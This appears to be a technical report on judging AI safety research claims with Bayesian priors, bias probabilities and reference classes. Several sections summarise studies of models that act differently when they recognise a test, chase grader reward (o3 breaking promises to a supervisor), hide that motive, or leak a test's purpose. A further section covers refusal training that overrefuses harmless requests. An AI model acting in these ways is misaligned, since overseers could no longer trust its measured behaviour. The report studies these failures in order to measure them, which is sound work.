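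The website uses these figures to dispute Ioannidis's claim that most published findings are false. For that claim to be true, fewer than about 10 in every 100 tests would have to be significant, a rate the website considers unrealistically low. That is reasonable for psychology experiments with human volunteers, but an AI laboratory could easily test a hundred prompts or training settings to find six that look good. Z-curve also needs a large collection of exact test results, which are scarce in this field because many papers report only percentages. It would also rate a consistently biased test as powerful, since biased and powerful tests both produce very small p-values.

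A reader can also calculate a fail-safe N for a single published result. Pooling it with N null studies of the same size divides its z by √(N + 1), so it stops being significant once N exceeds

(z/1.96)² − 1.

This expression also appears in the formula for Matthews' sceptical prior, which is why the two methods can agree. It equals 0.7 in the running example, so one unpublished null study would be enough. Two would be needed for a single result with p = 0.001, and 17 for the version with 10,000 responses per model.

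It is hard to believe that 17 clinical trials went unpublished, but one engineer might run 17 AI evaluations in a week. The formula also assumes that the missing studies have an average effect of exactly zero. If a technique does nothing and researchers publish only the favourable results, the unpublished results will average slightly below zero, so fewer of them are needed to overturn the published result. A large fail-safe N is therefore less reassuring in AI research than in medicine, and it offers no reassurance against a fault that affects every study.

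### A floor under the required prior

Ioannidis represents such faults by adding a *bias probability*, u, to Bayes' theorem. He defines u as the proportion of analyses that should not have produced a finding but that researchers report as one because of flaws in the design, data, analysis or presentation. For a safety technique, u is the probability that a study would report a gain for reasons other than chance even if the technique had no effect.

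Write α for the significance threshold and β for the probability that the test misses a real effect. A study of a useless technique reports a gain by chance with probability α, and bias adds a share u of the remaining cases. A study of a working technique reports a gain with probability 1 − β, and bias again adds a share u of the rest. The likelihood ratio in favour of a real effect is

(1 − β + uβ) / (α + u(1 − α)).

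With 80% power, a 5% significance threshold and no bias, a significant result multiplies the prior odds that an improvement is real by 16. Goodman and Greenland calculate that this factor falls to 5.7 if bias turns 10% of would-be negative results into positive ones (u = 0.1), and to 2.6 if it turns 30% (u = 0.3).

Now suppose the sample grows so large that chance errors disappear. A working technique always produces a reported gain, and a useless one does so with probability u, so the ratio can't exceed 1/u. Ioannidis states the consequence as a ceiling. If R is the prior odds, the probability that the finding is true is at most 1 − u/(R + u). The next step, which turns his ceiling into a required prior, is a derivation made here. Setting the ceiling to 95% and solving for R gives

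required prior odds = 19u.

For an acceptable false positive risk (FPR) other than 5%, (1 − FPR)/FPR replaces 19. The company breaks even when this factor equals C/B, the cost of a mistake divided by the benefit of success, so the prior odds must then be at least u × C/B.

Suppose that bias, when it occurs, produces the same sizes of gain as a working technique. A useless technique can then produce the data through bias, with probability u, or through chance. BF₀₁ with bias is therefore u + (1 − u) × (BF₀₁ without bias), which cannot fall below u. The table shows the priors required for a 5% risk, with the part due to chance calculated as −e × p × ln p.

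| Bias probability u | 1,000 responses per model | 10,000 responses per model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | about one in a trillion |
| 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

The figures in the last column are already at the floor, so even a million responses would not change them. If u is 0.2, collecting ten times as much data lowers the required prior only from 0.85 to 0.79. A team with that much bias would do better to improve its test than to run it for longer. A reader who gives a technique a 50% chance of working can reach a 5% risk only if u is below about 0.053.

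The derivation assumes that a technique either works or doesn't, a simplification that Ioannidis's model took largely from the interpretation of medical tests, according to *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* It also treats u as fixed, although a larger study may use more varied prompts and so reduce bias. Finally, it counts any reported gain the same, regardless of its size. If bias in some kind of test rarely lowers the measured rate by more than a tenth, a study that finds the rate halved is much better evidence than the formula allows.

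A bigger gain can also be more suspicious. Ioannidis imagines a field with no true effects, in which researchers have linked 60 nutrients to a tumour, each with a relative risk of 1.2 to 1.4. Those figures measure only the field's bias, and among such fields, the ones reporting the largest effects are the most biased. A safety researcher who sees harmful responses fall from 40% to almost nothing should check the grader before accepting the result.

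Goodman and Greenland object to the whole approach. Ioannidis tried values of u from 0.1 to 0.8, and they point out that even 0.1, his figure for large and well-designed trials, nearly triples the false positive rate. In his examples, only study designs that start with a prior of at least 50% end with a probability above 50%. They consider the argument partly circular and want strong empirical support for his values of u. Ioannidis answers that his estimates match the rates at which later research refutes different kinds of study, while estimates that ignore bias do not.

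They also think he groups together practices that do different amounts of damage. Suppose a trial finds that a heart drug has no clear effect on deaths (p = 0.20) but improves heart function (p = 0.001). The researchers might report both results and emphasise the second, report only the second, or manipulate the data until the drug appears to save lives. Only manipulating the data misstates the evidence for the effect they claim. The other two practices are as bad only if one assumes the drug has no effect on anything.

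They are right that u needs a separate value for each claim. The drug study may have a low u as evidence about heart function and a high u as evidence about survival. The circularity is less of a problem when Bayes' theorem is used in reverse, because the reader can state a value of u, see what prior it requires and argue about both. Anyone who disagrees with 0.2 can use 0.05, but zero would be hard to defend for a new kind of AI test.

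### Mrs Stewart's cards

E. T. Jaynes reached a similar conclusion from an actual experiment on extra-sensory perception. In *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of his textbook on probability theory, he considers a woman who reportedly guessed 9,410 cards correctly in 37,100 attempts. Guessing at random should give about 7,420, with a standard deviation of 77, so her score was 25.8 standard deviations above chance. If chance and telepathy were the only explanations, the likelihood ratio would be about 10¹³⁶ in favour of telepathy, which would outweigh any reasonable prior against it.

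Jaynes was not persuaded, because he could think of perhaps a hundred other explanations. The experimenters might have made mistakes in their records or left out Mrs Stewart's bad days. She might have used a small mirror, or somebody might have invented the data. He calls all of these "deception", even the honest mistakes. Each could produce her score about as easily as telepathy could, so the data rule out only chance, as with Good's guesser who might have seen the list.

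He put his own prior odds on ESP at 10⁻¹⁰. To be 95% sure of it after an overwhelming result, he would have needed the probability of all forms of deception together to be below about 5 × 10⁻¹². This is the bias floor, with deception in place of u. A more extreme score can therefore make a reader more certain that something went wrong, because it makes luck a less likely explanation and leaves mainly deception. Suspicion was justified in this case, since in 1978 Betty Markwick found evidence that Samuel Soal, who ran the experiments, had manipulated the data in a related series with another guesser.

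The same reasoning can lead people to reject a true claim. Educated people in Laplace's youth dismissed reports of stones falling from the sky, and changed their minds only after meteorites fell at Laigle in 1803. Jaynes met the same disbelief when he and a colleague, G. L. Bretthorst, published a method for analysing signals that improved resolution by orders of magnitude. He thought readers would have believed a 50% improvement at once, but they found it more likely that he and Bretthorst were charlatans than that the reported improvement was real. He persuaded them by giving away the computer programs, so that doubters could try the method on data they chose. More results from his own laboratory would have been less persuasive, because they would not have lowered the readers' estimate of u. Safety researchers can do something similar by releasing the retrained model and letting sceptics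 write the tests.

### When the model recognises the test

A language model may behave differently when it recognises a test, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. Suppose the control and retrained models in the running example would each do harm in 5% of ordinary conversations and never in a conversation they recognised as a test. If the control recognised 20% of the test prompts and the retrained model 60%, the measured rates would be 4% and 2%. The paper would report that the technique halved harm, although users would see no improvement.

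The false gain appears because training changed how often the model recognises the test. If both models recognised 20% of the prompts, their measured rates would both be 4%. Equal awareness in both models, like random errors by an AI judge, can hide a real gain but can't create a false one. Researchers therefore need to measure awareness in both models, especially when the safety training resembles the test.

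A related fault can arise from *reinforcement learning*, in which an automated grader scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The model may learn to do whatever it expects the grader to reward, even when its developers want something else. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. It is hard to detect because, when the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves the same way as one trying to do what they want.

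The researchers separated the motives by changing the model's beliefs. They trained two copies of one model, each on its own set of thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and company leaders insist on honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty and the leaders insist on finishing the task at all costs. A model that cares about its developers' wishes should follow the leaders in both cases, and a reward-seeker should follow the grader. The researchers used training to instil these beliefs because a model that read them in a prompt might recognise the set-up as a test.

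They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then needs that tool to complete its task. The table shows how often each version broke the promise, with each figure based on about 300 attempts.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
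|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's rate before this extra training was also close to 87%. Training it on documents saying that the grader rewards honesty, even though the company's leaders want the task finished, brought the rate down to 9%. If a paper had presented this training as a safety technique, the reported gain would have been very large, with a tiny p-value. But the improvement might last only as long as the model expected someone to grade it for honesty. A second test, in which the model is under pressure to falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

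The method seems to measure what it is meant to. Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, the user and the company's leaders respectively. The method mostly identified the right target, with mixed results for the version trained to please users. Another version, trained to cheat on its tasks for reward, shifted towards the grader's preferred coding style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. In the same comparison for Kimi K2.5, the version trained to cheat shifted by 15 points and the original by 2. Across 14 coding tests, o3's preference for the grader over other authorities grew during training, although the increase was small or uncertain on some of them.

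Models may also conceal this motive in tests designed to find it. Højmark and colleagues give hand-picked examples in which one model reasons that it should side with users because graders would reward that choice, and GPT-5.5 treats a conflict between grader and user as a test. Reading a model's written reasoning won't catch every case. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

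None of this gives a value for u. The fall from 87% to 9% shows how large a false gain could be in one model, but not how often safety techniques produce such gains, and the researchers deliberately implanted the beliefs in versions of o3 that had received no safety training. The study suggests that u depends on how a developer trained the model. A technique's result may therefore need a higher prior in a model that has had much more reinforcement learning than in a lightly trained one. Højmark and colleagues also cite earlier work in which alignment training carried over to new situations significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders during training.

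### Tests narrower than the claim

Even a model that never recognises a test can produce a misleading gain if the test covers less than the claim. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that researchers can't safely deploy a powerful model where it could do serious harm and wait to see whether it misbehaves. They have to measure substitutes, such as scores on honesty tests, and judge what those scores imply about the behaviour they care about. The heart trial had the same difficulty, since better heart function need not mean fewer deaths.

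A technique that trains a model to keep promises about file-editing tools will probably reduce broken promises about those tools. If a paper claims only that, u might be 0.05, and the required prior in a very large study is 0.49. If the paper claims that the technique makes models honest, u is the probability that training with no effect on general honesty would still improve this one score. That could easily be 0.5, which requires a prior of 0.90. These values of u are illustrative, but the same experiment can support the narrow claim much better than the broad one, which usually also has a lower prior.

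AI systems now do some of this research, which may add new errors. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a research agent that names a file scheming_test.py, which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. They also argue that training AI research agents to satisfy human reviewers leaves mainly the errors that reviewers miss. If so, u could be higher for polished automated research than its quality suggests, although their argument is largely theoretical.

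### Measuring and reducing the bias

Researchers can measure part of u directly by testing techniques they know are useless. They could retrain several models on neutral text, run each one through the full procedure of testing, grading and choosing what to report, and count how often a gain appears beyond what chance would produce. If none of 20 dummy techniques shows a gain, u is probably below about 0.14. Showing that it is below 0.05 takes 59 dummies with no false gains, which requires a lot of compute if each needs its own training run. The check also misses biases that only the real technique would cause. For example, training on thousands of similar tests might teach a model to recognise a safety test, which neutral text won't do.

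Replication helps if the new study has different faults. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, show that repeating a study can raise the probability that its finding is true. They cite a survey of gene associations in which only six of 166 repeatedly studied findings replicated consistently. If two very large studies each have a u of 0.2 and their biases are independent, the probability that both report a false gain is 0.04, and the required prior falls from 0.79 to 0.43. A third such study lowers it to 0.13.

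If all three use the same test prompts and the same AI judge, a fault in either will affect them all, and the required prior could stay at 0.79. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that each seem to show that a model is safe but depend on one shared assumption about how models work. The papers would justify great confidence if counted as independent, but they all fail if the assumption is wrong. A second study with new prompts, human graders and records of how people use the model would therefore lower the required prior more than ten further runs of the original test.

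## Finding evidence for a prior

For a false positive risk of 5%, the running example requires a prior of at least 0.71, or 0.85 if the bias probability is 0.2. To accept the result, a reader needs a reason from outside the study to think the technique was that likely to work before anyone saw the data. Possible sources for such a reason differ greatly in strength.

### Earlier results on the same technique

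The best evidence for a prior is an earlier test of the same technique by different researchers. The reader can apply Bayes' theorem in its usual direction to that test and use the resulting posterior as the prior for the new study. Suppose a reader first gave the technique a one-in-ten chance of working, and another laboratory then tested it on the same model and found a gain with p = 0.001. By the −e × p × ln p formula, this result is at most 53 times as probable if the technique works as if it does nothing. Multiplying the initial odds of 1 to 9 by this maximum gives a new prior of 0.86, which is higher than the running example requires.

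That is the most the earlier study could contribute, and it assumes no bias. If u is 0.2, the ratio falls from 53 to about 4.7 and the new prior is 0.34, below the 0.85 now required. If the other laboratory's test had 80% power and found nothing significant, the one-in-ten prior would drop to about 2%, so readers who look only for supporting studies will end up with priors that are too high.

Usually the earlier study used a different model or measured a different behaviour. Write P for the probability that the technique worked in the earlier setting, t for the probability that a technique which worked there also works here, and s for the probability that it works here despite failing there. The prior for the new setting is then

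P × t + (1 − P) × s.

With P at 0.86, t at 0.6 and s at 0.05, the prior is 0.52, below the required 0.71. Reaching 0.71 would take a t of at least 0.82, so the reader can ask whether about four in five techniques that work on the first model also work on the second. A paper that tries one technique on several models gives a rough estimate of t, but if the technique worked on four models out of five, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0.38 to 0.96.

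The scepticism limit requires an estimate of how large the effect might be, and published estimates tend to be too large. The Open Science Collaboration's 2015 replication of 100 psychology studies found effects that were, on average, half the size of the originals. If an earlier safety study had also found an odds ratio of 2.04, halving the effect on the log scale would reduce the ratio to 1.43, or a 30% cut in the odds of harm. That is less than the 47% cut for which the running example needs support.

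Applying the earlier estimate to a new model also adds uncertainty. If effects vary between models with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log-odds scale, the estimate's standard error rises from 0.278 to √(0.278² + 0.5²), or 0.57. Even without the halving, the 95% range for the odds ratio then runs from 0.67 to 6.3. This range includes 1, which means no effect, although the earlier result was significant for the model the researchers tested. The 0.5 is only illustrative, and few readers would know the true figure.

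### Success rates at software companies

If nobody has tested the technique before, a reader can ask how often similar ideas work. Statisticians call the group of similar cases a *reference class*. Some of the best records come from software companies, which test product changes by showing each user one of two versions at random (*A/B testing*). The larger companies start more than 100 such tests every working day and can count the failures as well as the successes.

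Colquhoun wrote that "we hardly ever have a valid value for this prior". Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, agree in general but argue that companies with thousands of past experiments can estimate it well. They collected published success rates and calculated the false positive risk for all significant improvements, assuming 80% power and a 2.5% chance that a useless change shows a significant improvement. The last two columns of the table apply the same success rates to the running example, using the −e × p × ln p formula.

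| Source of the rate | Ideas that work | False positive risk for all significant improvements | Minimum risk for the running example | Largest p-value that could meet a 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 5.9% | 20% | 0.0015 |
| Avinash Kaushik, web analyst | 20% | 11.1% | 34% | 0.0007 |
| Bing | 15% | 15.0% | 42% | 0.0004 |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | 22.0% | 53% | 0.0003 |
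| Airbnb search | 8% | 26.4% | 59% | 0.0002 |

Even the highest rate is less than half the prior of 0.71 that the running example requires. Employees thought all of these changes were worth testing, so a team's enthusiasm for a technique can't justify a prior that high by itself. The rates are rough, since the companies may count successes differently, and Kohavi and colleagues offer them only as ballpark figures.

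A success rate should also be the share of ideas that truly work, which differs from the share of tests that came out significant. In a comment on the paper, Kohavi gives a formula for converting one into the other. Rearranged for the probability of a real effect, it is

prior = (share of tests that are significant − α) / (power − α).

If 20 of a laboratory's last 100 safety experiments showed a significant improvement at α = 2.5%, the prior is 23% with 80% power and 37% with 50% power. Kohavi also suggests repeating borderline results, as Airbnb's search team did with p-values between 0.01 and 0.10. Both methods need a record of every experiment, including those nobody wrote up.

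*False Discovery in A/B Testing* estimates that about 70% of the effects in 2,766 experiments on a commercial testing platform were truly zero. The other 30% or so include changes that made things worse, which suggests that the prior for an improvement is below 0.3.

With enough past experiments, a company can estimate a whole distribution of effects, an approach called *empirical Bayes*. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) describes a version in which past data determine the size of the lump of probability at zero and the width of the bell curve around it.

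A simpler version uses a single bell curve and moves each new estimate towards the average of the earlier ones. *Learning Across Experiments and Time* (2025) gives the formula as

adjusted estimate = (1 − B) × μ + B × y, where B = τ² / (τ² + v).

Here μ and τ are the mean and standard deviation of the true effects in the reference class, y is the new estimate and v is its variance. Suppose earlier safety techniques had an average log odds ratio of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3. B is then 0.54 for the running example, and the estimated odds ratio falls from 2.04 to 1.61, so the expected cut in the odds of harm is 38% instead of 51%. The formula assumes that the new technique comes from the same distribution as the old ones, but according to the paper, real experiments often violate this assumption.

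### A reference class put to the test

Reference classes can show that a result is implausible. Biswas, Abell and Chacko (2023) reported that rounding the corners of elements on a web page increased clicks by 55%, based on 919 visits (p = 0.037). *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) compared this with databases of similar tests, where even the most successful kinds of button change had effects under 7%. At Airbnb, the average successful change to search improved bookings and other conversions by 0.3%.

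The study's 95% interval for the increase ran from 0.27 to 7.71 percentage points, so Matthews' formula gives a scepticism limit of 9.6 points. The original design had a click rate of 7.2%. The finding would therefore be credible only if rounded corners could plausibly more than double the click rate, and nothing in the databases supports an effect that large.

Kohavi and colleagues then ran three experiments with about seven million users. The combined estimate was a 0.21% increase (p = 0.08). The reference class had provided good reason to doubt the earlier result, although it couldn't have shown whether the true effect was 0.2% or zero.

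### Why a replication rate is not a prior

In the 2015 psychology replication project, 97% of the original studies had reported significant results, but only 36% of the replications did. Using 36% as the prior for a new psychology experiment would be wrong. That figure is closer to a posterior, because it describes findings that had already produced a positive result.

To recover the prior, a reader has to remove the evidence that the original studies provided. If the replications had 90% power, Kohavi's formula suggests that about 36% of the original findings were real, or odds of 0.57. Dividing those odds by 16, the likelihood ratio for a significant result at 80% power, gives a prior of about 3.5%. If bias turned one in ten negative results into positive ones, the ratio is 5.7 and the prior is about 9%. The original studies may also have had less than 80% power, which would raise the prior.

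The 36% is still useful for judging a single published finding when a reader knows nothing else about it. It suggests a false positive risk of roughly 64% for a psychology result of that period. A reader who has the exact p-value should use the prior instead, because combining the p-value with the 36% would count the same evidence twice.

Machine learning would be a closer comparison for safety techniques, but *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) describes independent replications there as uncommon and the incentives to overturn published results as weak. Rerunning the original code is more common but less informative, because it can confirm the published numbers without showing whether the technique works on another model or with another training seed.

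### Choosing between classes

A technique belongs to many reference classes. Analytics Toolkit's *False Positive Risk in A/B Testing* points out that a test's false positive risk is always relative to some set of tests. Mayo had the same worry about choosing the urn.

Suppose the technique in the running example trains a model to refuse the same kinds of request that appear in the test. A reader might reasonably expect 80% of such techniques to lower the measured rate, since the training targets it directly. If the developer had already spent a year reducing harmful responses, the 10% rate at Booking.com might be a better guide, because the easy improvements would already have been made. The minimum false positive risk is 3% with a prior of 0.8 and 53% with a prior of 0.1.

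A reader who can't choose between the two classes can average their priors. Equal weights give a prior of 0.45 and a minimum risk of 13%. Stating the claim precisely usually helps more, since the first class includes "this training lowers the rate on requests of this kind" but not "this training makes the model safer". Later testing has overturned many published defences for AI models, so a claim that a technique withstands determined attackers deserves a lower prior than a claim about ordinary users.

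The company rates may be too low for a published technique, because A/B tests take so little effort that companies can try doubtful ideas, whereas a safety team may run small pilots before committing to a full study and drop techniques that fail them. Success in a pilot justifies raising the prior if the team reports every pilot and leaves the pilot data out of the final result.

### Forecasts by experts and models

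When there is no suitable record, researchers can ask people who know the field. Kohavi and colleagues did this for the rounded corners in December 2024, before any results were available, by polling 87 people who had each worked on more than ten A/B tests. All of them could read the original claim of a 55% increase, yet the largest prediction was 8.2%. The median was 0.1% and the average was 0.87%, close to the eventual result of 0.21%.

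They used the poll only to choose plausible effect sizes, because the respondents had selected themselves and nobody had checked their past accuracy. One question is also very little evidence. But these forecasters had seen the results of many similar experiments, so they'd had a chance to learn from their mistakes. Safety researchers get much less feedback of this kind.

The nearest equivalent in AI safety compares research proposals. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten safety researchers score proposals written by an AI model, discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. They kept 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored, with strong confidence, at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores agreed with that researcher's preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the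 time, with an interval of about ten points either way. Nearly all the other models were within the range expected from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are both among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

Agreement with expert labels doesn't measure how well someone predicts results. The researchers judged which proposal was better, and a good proposal often addresses a question whose answer nobody can predict. A researcher might prefer an experiment that is likely to fail, since a success would be important. So the 77% can't be used as the accuracy of the experts' forecasts, or the 60% as the accuracy of the model's. Baig and colleagues cite 2025 work by Wen and colleagues and by Si and colleagues that judges research ideas by their experimental results. A forecaster would have to pass this kind of test before anyone relied on their priors.

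The disagreements in *TASTE* are more relevant to priors than its scores. Before discussion and filtering, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and found that the most common cause of disagreement, at 23%, was different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. Some of the disagreement may be due to haste, since the researchers had about six minutes per proposal and another four for discussion. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion.

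Other tests of research judgement also don't measure how well models predict whether a technique works. In *TastyBench*, models were poor at predicting how quickly papers would gather citations, which depends on fashion as well as whether the findings are true. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) asked models to choose between an experiment design from a published paper and a copy with a deliberate flaw. Claude Opus 5 was right 77.9% of the time, although models tended to favour flawed designs that looked more specific or conventional. A model with this skill could help a reader estimate the bias probability, but not how likely the technique was to work.

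Even skilled forecasters would move the prior only modestly. If a panel endorses 77% of the techniques that work and 23% of those that don't, its endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 0.77/0.23, or 3.3, which raises a prior of 0.1 to only 0.27. A panel with 60% accuracy would raise it to 0.14. Reaching the 0.71 required in the running example would require a panel that is right about 96% of the time. Laboratories could measure their staff's accuracy by asking for a probability before each experiment and comparing the answers with the results.

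### The missing record for alignment

The company rates and the psychology replications exist because people recorded failures and checked successes. Navaie's 2026 paper includes a small pilot on how often alignment researchers check successes. Of the ten papers he examined, four were about training models on human feedback, three about safety evaluation and deliberate attacks, two about the internal workings of models and one about robustness. None of the ten cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attack study of its central claim. The 95% interval for the share of papers that cite such a check is 0 to 27.8%.

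Navaie thinks the upper limit is enough to show that the practice can't be common. That is a lot to conclude from ten papers that one person coded, and he describes the figures as indicative until he completes a study of at least 30 papers with a second coder. The measure also misses later checks. A paper introducing a new technique could cite an outside audit, but is unlikely to cite a replication because nobody has had time to run one. The pilot is better evidence that readers can't expect to find verification in the original paper than that nobody ever verifies the claims.

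Failures are just as hard to count. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise training methods against ten kinds of misbehaviour, and the strongest methods significantly reduced the behaviour they targeted. This is encouraging for those methods, but calculating a success rate would also require the results of all the others. Automated research could make such a record easier to keep, since the agents can log every attempt.

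*Empirical Bayes for compound adaptive experiments* (2026) proposes a way to estimate a prior from a meta-analysis even when researchers may have *p-hacked* their studies, adjusting them until the results looked significant. But a meta-analysis needs comparable effects, and safety papers often test different models and define harm differently.

A small record would give only a rough estimate of the prior. If independent teams thoroughly tested ten comparable techniques and found that six worked, the 95% interval for the success rate would run from 31% to 83%. Over that range, the minimum false positive risk for the running example falls from 22% to 2.5%. With 60 successes out of 100, the interval narrows to 50–69%, which is still below 0.71. By the time anyone had tested 100 techniques that thoroughly, many of the results would be about models that companies no longer use.

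## Applying the procedure to published safety claims

This section applies the procedure to four papers from 2026. Two propose new training methods, one reports a search for training methods by AI agents, and one changes how teams of agents divide responsibility for safety. The required priors are this report's own calculations from the published figures, with bias probabilities (u) of 0.05 and 0.2. They are lower bounds because they use −e × p × ln p for the evidence against chance. As before, at a 5% false positive risk the required prior is at least 0.49 when u is 0.05 and at least 0.79 when u is 0.2. At a 1% risk, these minimums rise to 0.83 and 0.95.

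### A model trained on its own refusals

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, can lose some of their safety training when developers train them further on maths and code. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) propose a repair that needs no stronger model as a teacher. They put an instruction to refuse in front of each harmful prompt and record the model's reasoning and answer. For benign prompts, they record the model's normal response. They discard any response that a second model, Llama Guard, classes as unsafe, then fine-tune the original model on the rest, with the instruction removed from the prompts.

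The method was tested on several sizes of Qwen3 and of a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. The paper's main results table gives percentages without counts or intervals, but they have two decimal places, which is enough to recover the counts. The rates on StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, include 66.45%, 33.87% and 11.82%, which are 208, 106 and 37 out of 313. The rates on WildJailbreak are multiples of 0.05, which suggests 2,000 prompts, and those on HarmBench fit 602. The table below shows the results for the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B.

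| Test | Prompts | Harmful before | Harmful after | Odds ratio | z | Cut in odds at the scepticism limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 602 | 412 | 243 | 3.20 | 9.6 | 5% |
| StrongReject | 313 | 208 | 106 | 3.87 | 8.0 | 8% |
| WildJailbreak | 2,000 | 1,056 | 759 | 1.83 | 9.4 | 3% |

StrongReject has the fewest prompts and gives the largest p-value, about 10⁻¹⁵, but the required prior is still only about 2 in a trillion for a 5% risk and 11 in a trillion for a 1% risk. These figures don't account for both models having answered the same prompts, but this makes no practical difference when p is this small.

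An unusually lucky training run is unlikely to explain these gains, although differences between runs could still matter because the comparison is between two particular models. The smallest gain in the table is 14.9 percentage points, far more than the 2.3 points between seeds in *Safety for Whom?*. The next larger model, Qwen3-1.7B, improved by an average of 24 points over the three tests, compared with 25 for the smaller one. A search through many versions of the method is also an unlikely explanation, because even if the team had tried 1,000 versions and published the best, the required prior would still be about 2 in a billion.

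The result could still be biased, since the easiest way to lower a rate of harmful answers is to refuse everything. DirectRefusal, a rival method in the same table that trains a model to refuse without reasoning first, lowered Qwen3-0.6B's rate on StrongReject to 11.8%, far below ThinkSafe's 33.9%. But it also made the model refuse 83.6% of the harmless requests in XSTest, another test. Blanket refusal can't account for ThinkSafe's gain, because with ThinkSafe these refusals rose only from 13 to 16 out of 250, a change of 1.2 percentage points with a 95% interval from about −3 to 5.

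Another possibility is that any fine-tuning on safe answers to these prompts would lower the rate of harmful answers, however the data were generated. SafeChain, another rival method, is a useful control because it uses the same prompts with answers from a larger model. On StrongReject, it raised the rate from 66% to 73% in the smallest model and from 36% to 58% in the next one. Training on supposedly safe answers therefore doesn't guarantee a better score.

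The percentages could still be biased. Training kept only the responses that Llama Guard accepted, so if a similar guard graded the tests, the model may partly have learned to satisfy the grader. The model may also recognise well-known harmful requests as test questions. A u of 0.05 seems reasonable for the narrow claim that ThinkSafe makes these models refuse more requests of this kind. For the claim that it protects them against determined attackers, a u of 0.5 might be more accurate, which would require a prior of at least 0.90.

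The rival methods also give a rough prior. Of the five in the table, four lowered the StrongReject rate of Qwen3-0.6B and three lowered that of Qwen3-1.7B. All five were already published, so these results show how often a published method carries over to a new model. A brand-new idea should have a somewhat lower prior. Lee, Park and colleagues also prove that a model's own filtered answers to benign prompts are the safe training targets closest to its original behaviour. This is a reason to expect the model to keep its reasoning ability, which fell only from 44.9% to 44.0% on average, but not to expect less harm.

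If u is 0.05, a reader can accept the narrow claim at a 5% risk only if they already believed that this kind of training had about a 50% chance of working. If u is 0.2, that prior chance must be about 80%.

### The best of 150 methods

The number of attempts matters much more in a large search. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set AI agents to work on ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and following instructions hidden in a document (*prompt injection*). Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each kind for up to 48 hours. For each attempt, an agent read the literature and the other copies' results, wrote a short paper describing a new method, and trained a small open model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks.

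A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that failed to improve any one of the benchmarks scored zero overall. The agents described 1,601 methods, and each winner was the best of roughly 150, which biases its score upwards.

Chen and colleagues used two further tests to deal with this. From the leading methods for each kind of misbehaviour, they chose the one that did best on a benchmark the agents had never seen. They then tested it with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and talks to the trained model, while a judge rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10. The Petri scores were not used to choose the method, so their p-values do not have to be corrected for the 150 attempts.

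The paper reports enough detail for one such calculation. In 100 three-turn conversations designed to provoke deception, the winning model scored 5.65 (95% interval ±0.61) and the untrained model scored 7.5. The untrained model's interval appears only in a graph, but the paper describes a difference of 0.6 between it and another method as significant, so the untrained model's standard error can't be much more than 0.3, about the same as the winning model's. The improvement of 1.85 points has a standard error of about 0.44, which gives z = 4.2 and a p-value of about 0.00003. The required prior is 1.4% for a 5% risk and 7% for a 1% risk, and the scepticism limit is 0.45 points on the ten-point scale.

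If the researchers had used Petri to choose the winner from 150 methods, the corrected p-value would be 0.004, and the required priors would be 0.53 and 0.86. This correction is also relevant to another experiment in the paper, in which Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to raise its Petri score. The best attempt reached 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released, and the 65% is biased upward because that attempt was selected using the same score.

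Petri also shows that the last part of the search achieved little. Chen and colleagues audited four methods from different parts of the deception leaderboard. A method from the middle scored 5.42, slightly better than the winner's 5.65. For prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7, a middling method 2.5 and the winner 2.1. The researchers suggest several explanations, such as small models having little room to improve further, but four methods are too few to choose between these explanations. For a company, a benchmark score well above the median is therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another, even if both work.

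#### Gains that did not carry over

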